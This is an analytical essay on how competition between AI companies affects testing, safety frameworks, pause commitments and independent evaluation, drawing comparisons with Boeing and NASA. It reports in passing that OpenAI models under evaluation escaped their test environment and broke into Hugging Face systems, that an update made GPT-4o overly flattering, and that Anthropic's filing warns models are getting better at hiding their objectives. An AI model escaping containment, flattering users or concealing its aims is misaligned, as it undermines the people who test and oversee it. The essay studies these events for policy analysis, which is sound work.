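Even if every allegation about the launch is true, the hurry may not have caused the harm. The tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week were for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. More time for the same tests would probably not have shown how the model treated a distressed teenager over several months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so a relevant test would have needed to include such conversations. The company also had 11 months between the launch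 in May 2024 and the boy's death the following April to find and correct the fault, and a race with Google at the time of the launch does not explain why it had not done so.

Later that April, OpenAI made a better documented mistake with the same model when it released an update that made GPT-4o too flattering and agreeable. It withdrew the update within days. By its own account, some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a trial had liked it, and OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI did not mention a competitor, but a company that releases what users like despite its testers' doubts is responding to its market in some way.

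### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving employees and outside groups only days to test its newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that testing had lasted six months and that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a model designed to reason step by step. The newspaper's sources blamed competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. The Decoder noted that these reports came shortly before OpenAI revised its safety rules.

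OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is plausible, because a computer can run tests in an afternoon that once took people weeks. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests to keep up. It promised to continue slower, expert-led investigations.

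The number of days is therefore a poor measure of how much testing OpenAI did, but some dangers take time to find no matter how fast the computers are. A week of automated tests may miss a dangerous capability that a tester would find in the second month by following up something odd from the first. The insiders' account is worrying more because of the risk of missing such dangers than because of the shorter schedule itself.

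Testing less often can also have a harmless explanation. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

Companies have also published safety reports late or not issued them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first short account of its safety tests about three weeks later, saying that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February and took about as long to publish its safety report. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a separate report, saying that the model was not at the frontier.

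Rivalry is a plausible reason for these delays, but neither company gave it. The tests may have been done on time, but because the reports were late, outsiders could not check them while each model was new and most people were deciding whether to use it.

A more serious testing failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI models being evaluated escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on the incident as a warning against trusting past test results, not as evidence that the tests were rushed because of competition.

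### What the safety frameworks allow if a rival goes first

AI companies have publicly described how a competitor's behaviour might change their own in their frontier safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each capability calls for. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

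The promise to pause was never absolute. Anthropic had already said in a footnote to the October 2024 version that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that it would then be adding only a little to the total risk. In that case it would acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to regulate.

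Google made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every relevant developer applies them, and that its decision to adopt them might depend on whether others did. For example, securing one company's model does little to stop terrorists who can download an equally capable one elsewhere.

OpenAI followed in April 2025, writing that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only after confirming that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledging the adjustment, and judging that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, and mentioned Max Tegmark,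 who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival.

The condition about overall risk is less protective than it sounds. Suppose five developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and one drops its safeguards, raising its own chance to 1 per cent. The combined risk is now about 1.4 per cent. Each of the other four could relax to 0.3 per cent, still be much safer than the careless one, and say it was adding only 0.2 percentage points. If all four did so, the combined risk would rise to about 2.2 per cent, an increase of more than half.

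OpenAI might decide that even a 0.2-point increase was meaningful, and having to announce the change would expose it to criticism. In 2026, when OpenAI published a separate document on how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union, it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

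Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and removed the general promise to pause. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is the clearest admission so far that competition has weakened a safety commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. It added that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

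Competition was only one reason. Anthropic (2026) also found its danger thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

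Some of the safeguards Anthropic might have needed were also beyond any single company. It cited a study by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A company with no competitors would have had the same problem, but it would have lost much less by waiting for a solution, so rivalry still matters to the decision.

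The argument against pausing alone is reasonable if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and if staying at the frontier lets it improve their practices. But any developer can believe this about itself. If several companies each keep going because they believe the others are less careful, none will stop, even if all would prefer to.

Anthropic tried to limit this problem with three promises that depend on what its competitors do. The first two apply only to models it calls highly capable, which are those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

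| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own work? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model and clearly no competitor is close | To have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can show that they contain the risk | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it catches up |
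| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table does not cover a close race with a competitor whose safeguards are weak, which is when the pressure to hurry would be greatest. The promise in the first row ends when Anthropic loses its lead. This limit is understandable, because a pause does less good when someone else is about to build the same thing, but it means that Anthropic is bound to wait only when it has the least to lose by waiting.

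In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer, even where none of the three promises applied. It called this a clarification. Anthropic could still consider a pause and decide against it.

The new policy is stricter than the old one about explaining decisions. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify them. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, it must also describe what it knows about those companies' safeguards. In that case, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide.

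These rules would make it harder for Anthropic to use competition as an excuse without anyone noticing, but they would not stop it from going ahead if the board and the trust agreed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the change closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth much.

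The old policy did change what Anthropic did, so that conclusion goes too far. In May 2025 the company activated stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and it has kept them. Anthropic says these were a reasonable burden, so it kept its promise when doing so was fairly easy. Nobody knows whether it would have kept the promise when a pause meant falling behind, because it withdrew the promise before facing that choice.

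### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to discuss the conflict between safety and revenue again when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, says the law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

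About 90 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing deal with risks. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got around some of them. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a model with the wrong aims could undermine that research. Anthropic added that models were getting better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions might decline.

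These warnings are weaker evidence than statements about what a company has already done. Lawyers list as many risks as they can in a prospectus, because investors can sue over one the company failed to mention. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the main stage of training a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. A false claim of that kind would expose it to lawsuits, and the delay presumably put it at a disadvantage against competitors, since new models appear every few months.

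Anthropic could afford a longer delay. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had about $131 billion on hand, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent from the previous quarter. A three-month delay that wiped out all of that growth would have cost it about $5 billion in revenue, or 4 per cent of the money on hand.

The greater danger to Anthropic is losing its position. It has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, which makes sense only if its revenue keeps growing fast. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as a prediction that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. On his reading, the company will not slow frontier AI development unilaterally, and it played down the dangers and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious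 reason to reassure investors that such sacrifices will be limited, so the prospectus may understate how much Anthropic would give up.

It is not entirely clear who could make Anthropic delay a release. The trust generally elects a majority of the board, but the founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the power to delay a release would survive a missed revenue target. He suggests that boards estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch, since a company that has never budgeted for a pause will find it hard to choose one.

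### How well the link to rivals is documented

The table grades the main decisions by the evidence that competition influenced them, which is a separate question from whether they did any harm.

| Decision | Supposed influence of rivals | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude, 2023 | Other companies' public models had narrowed the gap | Admitted |
| OpenAI launches GPT-4o the day before Google's conference, 2024 | Executives wanted to take attention from Google | Reported by insiders and alleged in court |
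| Altman overrules staff who want more time, 2024 | He wanted to beat Google | Alleged in court |
| OpenAI shortens its tests, by 2025 | The company was trying to keep its lead | Reported by insiders |
| Google and OpenAI publish safety reports late, 2025 | They were in a hurry to release | Inference only |
| Google and OpenAI reserve the right to relax safeguards, 2025 | A rival might not apply the same ones | Admitted, as a possibility |
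| Anthropic drops its general promise to pause, 2026 | A company that paused alone would fall behind | Admitted |

These companies have admitted that competition influenced when they released models and what they promised, but none has admitted skipping a particular safety test because of a rival. It may never have happened, but a company would also have much more to lose by admitting it. A company that changes a public policy has to give some reason, whereas outsiders learn how a test was run only if someone tells them.

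### Delayed and restricted models

AI companies have also held models back. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use the model to produce misleading text. It released the full version that November, after finding little evidence of misuse. The delay did OpenAI little commercial harm because it was not yet selling a product.

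Later delays happened under much stronger competition. In June 2024, a month after the hurried launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI postponed the model's new voice feature, partly to make it better at refusing certain content. The company also needed time to prepare its computers for the feature. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, saying that it needed more safety tests and that OpenAI could not take it back once it was out. OpenAI released it in August.

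Anthropic has gone further with Mythos, a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. As of June 2026, Anthropic had not released the model widely and was using it with partners to find and fix such weaknesses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Withholding its most impressive model from most customers must have cost the company some sales, but it could still charge its partners, and news that a model was too dangerous to release was good publicity.

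Anthropic's dispute with the American government was more clearly expensive. According to Nolan, the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. One court ruled largely for Anthropic in August, but another upheld the label in September, and the company has asked for a rehearing. The dispute is about how customers use a model, not how carefully Anthropic tests it, but it does show that a developer in a close race can turn down a very large customer.

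Competition can also spread good practice. Anthropic hoped its first safety policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies try to outdo each other's safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Some companies also introduced biological-weapons filters similar to Anthropic's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still argues that companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety.

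He is probably right about the kinds of safety that customers notice. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its data, and an employer will pay for one that does not delete its files. A filter against biological weapons mostly protects people who are not customers, and it annoys biologists whose harmless questions it blocks. Companies adopted such filters anyway, perhaps because they feared a scandal or new laws, or because their staff thought it was right. These filters were also fairly cheap. Anthropic has said, however, that it cannot promise to adopt the more expensive safeguards unless its competitors do the same.

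## How well the comparison with Boeing fits AI developers

People who compare AI developers with Boeing usually rely on an argument with four premises.

1. AI developers are under strong pressure to be first.
2. Pressure of this kind reduces the effort that companies put into safety.
3. AI developers largely check their own work.
4. A serious failure of an AI system could be catastrophic.

If all four are true, the race makes a catastrophe more likely, but not necessarily likely, because a very small risk is still small when doubled. The histories of Boeing and NASA are not evidence of how much damage an AI system could do, so the last premise needs separate support.

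Barkett and colleagues published the fullest version of the argument in September 2026. They think AI companies' safety teams, tests and scaling policies may protect people less than they appear to, because an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. NASA drifted despite its mature procedures, and Boeing did so despite five decades of experience with the 737, while none of the leading AI developers is much more than a decade old. People also learn to judge frontier models mainly by building them, so outsiders become less able to keep up each year.

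The comparison with Boeing cannot prove that AI developers are drifting into treating danger as normal, because the full record of such drift becomes available only after an accident. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their policies, but both would also happen at organisations that were learning under difficult conditions. The timing of policy changes may help to tell the two apart. A company that is learning should change its policies after new safety findings, while one that is normalising danger should change them after moves by competitors.

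Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause shows how hard this test is to apply, because the company cited both competition and problems with its danger thresholds. A fair test would need to compare the dates of many revisions by several companies with the dates of rivals' releases and safety incidents.

AI developers also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and his colleagues accept this but doubt that awareness is enough. NASA lost *Columbia* even though everyone there knew about *Challenger*, which supports their doubt.

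Kroll and colleagues study many of the same disasters but reject the focus on "hypothetical future inventions" because they think it distracts from how people, software and organisations cause harm together now. In one of their examples, a health-care model used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. American hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been worried about bias.

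On this view, the organisational lessons apply whether or not AI could ever cause a catastrophe. That is right, but present and hypothetical dangers have become harder to tell apart. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. The escape was nowhere near a catastrophe, but people had long discussed this sort of event as a future possibility. It was also an ordinary organisational failure, since OpenAI was responsible for containing the models.

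### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how a race could reduce safety even if every competitor wants to avoid disaster. In the paper's model, each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its progress is c − s, so being careful slows it down. The team with the most progress builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

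Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between the teams. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.4, team B has 0.2, both know this, and e is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.8, B could win with any level below 0.6. B would do so, because winning at just under 0.6 would be worth almost 0.6 to it, while letting A win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. To prevent this, A has to lower its safety level to 0.4. B would then have to go below 0.2 to win, which would be worth less to it than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets by letting A win. B therefore lets A win, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

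Both teams would prefer a binding agreement that requires them to be fully careful. A would still win, and the result would be worth 1 to A instead of 0.4, and 0.5 to B instead of 0.2. Without an agreement, A could lose to B by being that careful.

The next table gives the chance of disaster if each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. In the formulas, n is the number of teams, m is the highest possible capability (here 0.5), and d is how far the leader is ahead of the second team.

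| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Three teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | m / (ne) | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| Only their own capability | c / (1 + e(n − 1)) | 78% | 81% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | d / e | 67% | 75% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility both increase the danger here, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability and hostility is very low, adding a third team slightly reduces the risk, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can take more care.

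Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. In the table, learning rivals' capabilities as well as their own reduces the danger or leaves it unchanged. But it can increase the danger if capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill matters more than risk-taking. For two teams with e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is then zero if they know nothing, 19 per cent if each knows only its own capability, and 23 per cent if each knows both, because the leader sometimes discovers that a rival is close behind.

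These results depend heavily on the assumption that each increase in care reduces speed by the same amount. If safety work also makes an AI system more useful, or if customers pay for it, a team can be careful without falling behind. The model also has a single finish line, after which nobody can correct anything. Real AI companies have released competing systems for years, so they have chances to learn from accidents and to respond when a rival breaks a promise. On the other hand, the teams in the model care only about their own results, and a value of 0 might greatly understate the harm to outsiders.

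The 60 per cent comes from the numbers in the example and is not an estimate for any real company. The model is better evidence that a race can be dangerous even when no competitor is reckless. The biologists Hill and Stein studied are a real but milder case, because those who came second lost only some of the credit.

### Handing the lead to others

The usual objection to slowing down is that a less careful developer will take the lead. In the race model, the effect on the risk of disaster can depend on whether that developer knows about the slowdown. Suppose A raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8 without telling anyone, and B keeps to its planned 0.2. B now wins, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent. But if B can see that A has slowed down, it can be more careful and still win. It would choose a level just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 40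 per cent.

A is worse off in both cases, so it would not slow down alone. A real competitor might also use the extra time to get further ahead instead of testing more. The objection is therefore strongest when the rival is close, careless and unable or unwilling to respond. It is weak when a company has a long lead, because the company would still be first after a short delay.

Boeing and Airbus compete for the same customers, but both must meet similar airworthiness rules, so neither can win an order by skipping a test that both regulators require. Common rules may also be why deregulating American fares did not lead to more accidents. But the airlines did not have to trust one another, because governments could ground their aircraft. Governments had also written many of the rules after crashes.

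AI developers that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has gone further and asked every frontier developer to let evaluators work inside the company. He calls this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", in a passage quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). His view is supported by the race model, in which a slowdown does more good when rivals can see it. However, an agreement among American companies would not bind developers in China.

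### Where aircraft and AI models differ

Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure of an airliner system should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Boeing gave MCAS the wrong hazard rating, but engineers could at least compare the design with an agreed limit. AI developers have no agreed limit and mostly set their own thresholds, and it is difficult to measure a model against them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

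That makes it hard to say how much safety margin an AI developer has. Developers can see the point of failure even less clearly than the companies Rasmussen described. NASA's engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring in thousandths of an inch, but, as Barkett and his colleagues acknowledge, people often cannot tell whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal.

Plane crashes are also easier to notice than AI failures. Two 737 MAXs crashed within five months, and investigators could compare their flight data. A chatbot's part in a suicide or a bad medical decision is much harder to isolate, so a fault could do harm for a long time before anyone connected the cases.

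AI models change every few months, whereas Boeing has been building versions of the 737 since the 1960s. A good record with one AI model is therefore weak evidence about the next. But AI developers can correct mistakes faster. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o within days, while Boeing needed 20 months to get the MAX flying again. Withdrawing a model quickly doesn't help if people have already downloaded it, or if the damage happens before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the faults behind the July incident arose much earlier in development, and that tests of a finished model could not have caught them.

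The biggest weakness in the comparison may be that AI models can fail in ways no test anticipates. The fault in MCAS was foreseeable, since an engineer asked about a single faulty sensor in 2015 and a better analysis could have answered the question. With an AI model, another month of testing might find nothing, in which case skipping that month would not have caused the failure. Competitive pressure would still matter if a developer with more time would have limited what the model could do or released it to fewer people first.

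Kroll and his colleagues think people exaggerate how unusual AI is, because complicated software has always surprised its makers. They also suggest that competition may help safety, because leading AI experts are in such demand that they can choose an employer partly by how seriously it takes safety. A Boeing engineer who wanted to design large airliners in the United States had no other company to go to. But when an AI expert leaves, the company may have one fewer person to object to unsafe decisions.

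### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some Boeing employees checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried nearly the reverse, letting people from outside organisations work in their offices.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). This is a real change from the older terms under which METR wrote an October review of an Anthropic risk report. Those terms allowed a veto, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"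 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but Anthropic did not use it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to selected models and records, and says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

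| | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays them? | Boeing | Not Anthropic, which supplies free use of its models | Not OpenAI, which covers computing costs |
| Who can remove material from their public reports? | They made none | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on models used only internally |
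| Who can stop a release? | The FAA | Anthropic | OpenAI |

METR and Transluce are more independent than Boeing's representatives, whose managers could affect their pay and careers. But Boeing's representatives were backed by a regulator that could refuse to certify an aircraft, while the evaluators can only publish their findings and hope that others act on them.

METR's first results from Anthropic show both the value and the limits of this kind of review. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated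 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement was not false, but it was slightly more confident than the private version of what the company believed. People learned of the difference because outsiders had read the private version. The FAA had no such chance to learn that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS.

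However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, before publication, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and it would be a good reason if faster rivals made the race more dangerous, but a company that was only protecting its lead would also want the evidence removed. Readers have to take METR's word for the conclusions, though they at least know that evidence is missing.

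Earlier in the year, METR had assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with less access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* said that, except where noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Evaluators with more access may therefore learn more but be able to tell the public a smaller share of it.

Refusing Anthropic's money protects METR's independence but may limit its size. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the October assessment for 11 weeks, and they held about 15 interviews. Anthropic plans a larger effort with Accenture, a consultancy. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Accenture earns money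 by helping businesses use AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers.

Gyges argues that METR cannot meaningfully check Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many METR staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. The last point is correct and important. But METR published a finding that Anthropic had reason to dislike, so calling the arrangement meaningless goes too far.

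OpenAI's terms are more restrictive, especially about staff. Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months. According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) adds that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

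Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The history of the MAX suggests that this lack of access matters a great deal. Investigators learned about the ten-second response, the worries over a single sensor and the wish to avoid simulator training largely from internal emails and presentations, and they would have learned much less from a formal safety assessment.

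OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. That may happen, since Transluce already plans a broader assessment in early 2027. Transluce will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over the company will see the findings that are not made public.

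The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. OpenAI's July accident happened while the company was still evaluating its models, and the public might never learn of similar problems in a model that OpenAI uses but does not sell. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers often allow this delay so that criminals cannot exploit a flaw before it is fixed. With other findings, customers might hear about a problem only after the model is released.

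### An accident investigator for AI

Barkett and his colleagues want evaluators who are not funded by AI developers and do not need their permission to get access. They also propose an AI equivalent of the NTSB, which is independent of the FAA and the manufacturers and publishes its findings in full.

OpenAI's July accident was a small test of this idea. The company published its own report, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated together. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post, criticises OpenAI's report for reflecting little on decision-making and safety culture, and finds the outside report far more revealing. This is one reader's opinion, but it fits the history of the MAX, since Boeing reviewed its own work on MCAS and concluded that it had followed the rules.

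METR and Redwood are private organisations and cannot force a company to hand over its records. A public investigator could have that power. Lawmakers would also need to define an AI accident, which is harder than defining a plane crash. They could start with events that companies can easily recognise, such as a model getting out of its test environment or being stolen.

An investigator would still have no power to make anyone follow its recommendations. The FAA, for example, did not require the changes to the DC-10 that the NTSB had recommended before the crash near Paris. Investigators also start work only after something has gone wrong, and Barkett and his colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might leave nobody able to recover from it or work out what happened. Such a body would therefore do the most good by investigating near misses.

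### Protected reporting and the power to delay

Many near misses become known only if employees report them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA, lets pilots and others report mistakes and hazards confidentially. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. Kroll and his colleagues mention similar systems in medicine, and Barkett and his colleagues want one for AI.

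Boeing's record suggests that such a scheme would help with only some problems. Confidentiality might have reassured the employees who said in Boeing's 2016 survey that they feared the consequences of reporting undue pressure. But Ed Pierson gave his warning about the Renton factory under his own name, and Boeing kept the production line running. The engineers who accepted MCAS's reliance on a single sensor seem to have believed the design was safe, so they would have had nothing to report.

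Confidentiality would be harder to provide at an AI company than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, but only a few people may know about a particular training run, and their managers could easily guess who had reported it. Legal protection against dismissal would probably help employees more than removing their names from reports. OpenAI's rules for its assessors make confidential reporting harder, because an employee who is not on the approved list cannot have a serious conversation with an assessor without the company finding out.

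A report also has to reach someone who can delay a release. Barkett and his colleagues want to give safety staff that power and prevent the managers responsible for the release from overruling them. They would also require positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release. That would return the burden of proof to the people who want to go ahead, where it should have been the night before the *Challenger* launch.

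Kroll and his colleagues describe a working example from large technology companies, called an error budget. Suppose managers agree that a website should be available 99.9 per cent of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If outages use up those minutes, the engineers stop launching new features until the site is reliable again. Managers can usually overrule this, but they have to explain why afterwards. The method works partly because managers accept the limit before they know which launch it will delay.

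It also works because failures cost the company money and are easy to measure in minutes. Neither is reliably true of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers. A developer could still decide in advance that certain test results, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor, would automatically postpone a release. Kroll and his colleagues think that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment has to be imposed from outside, for example through regulation. Anthropic made a voluntary commitment of this kind, a promise to pause, and later abandoned it, which supports their view.
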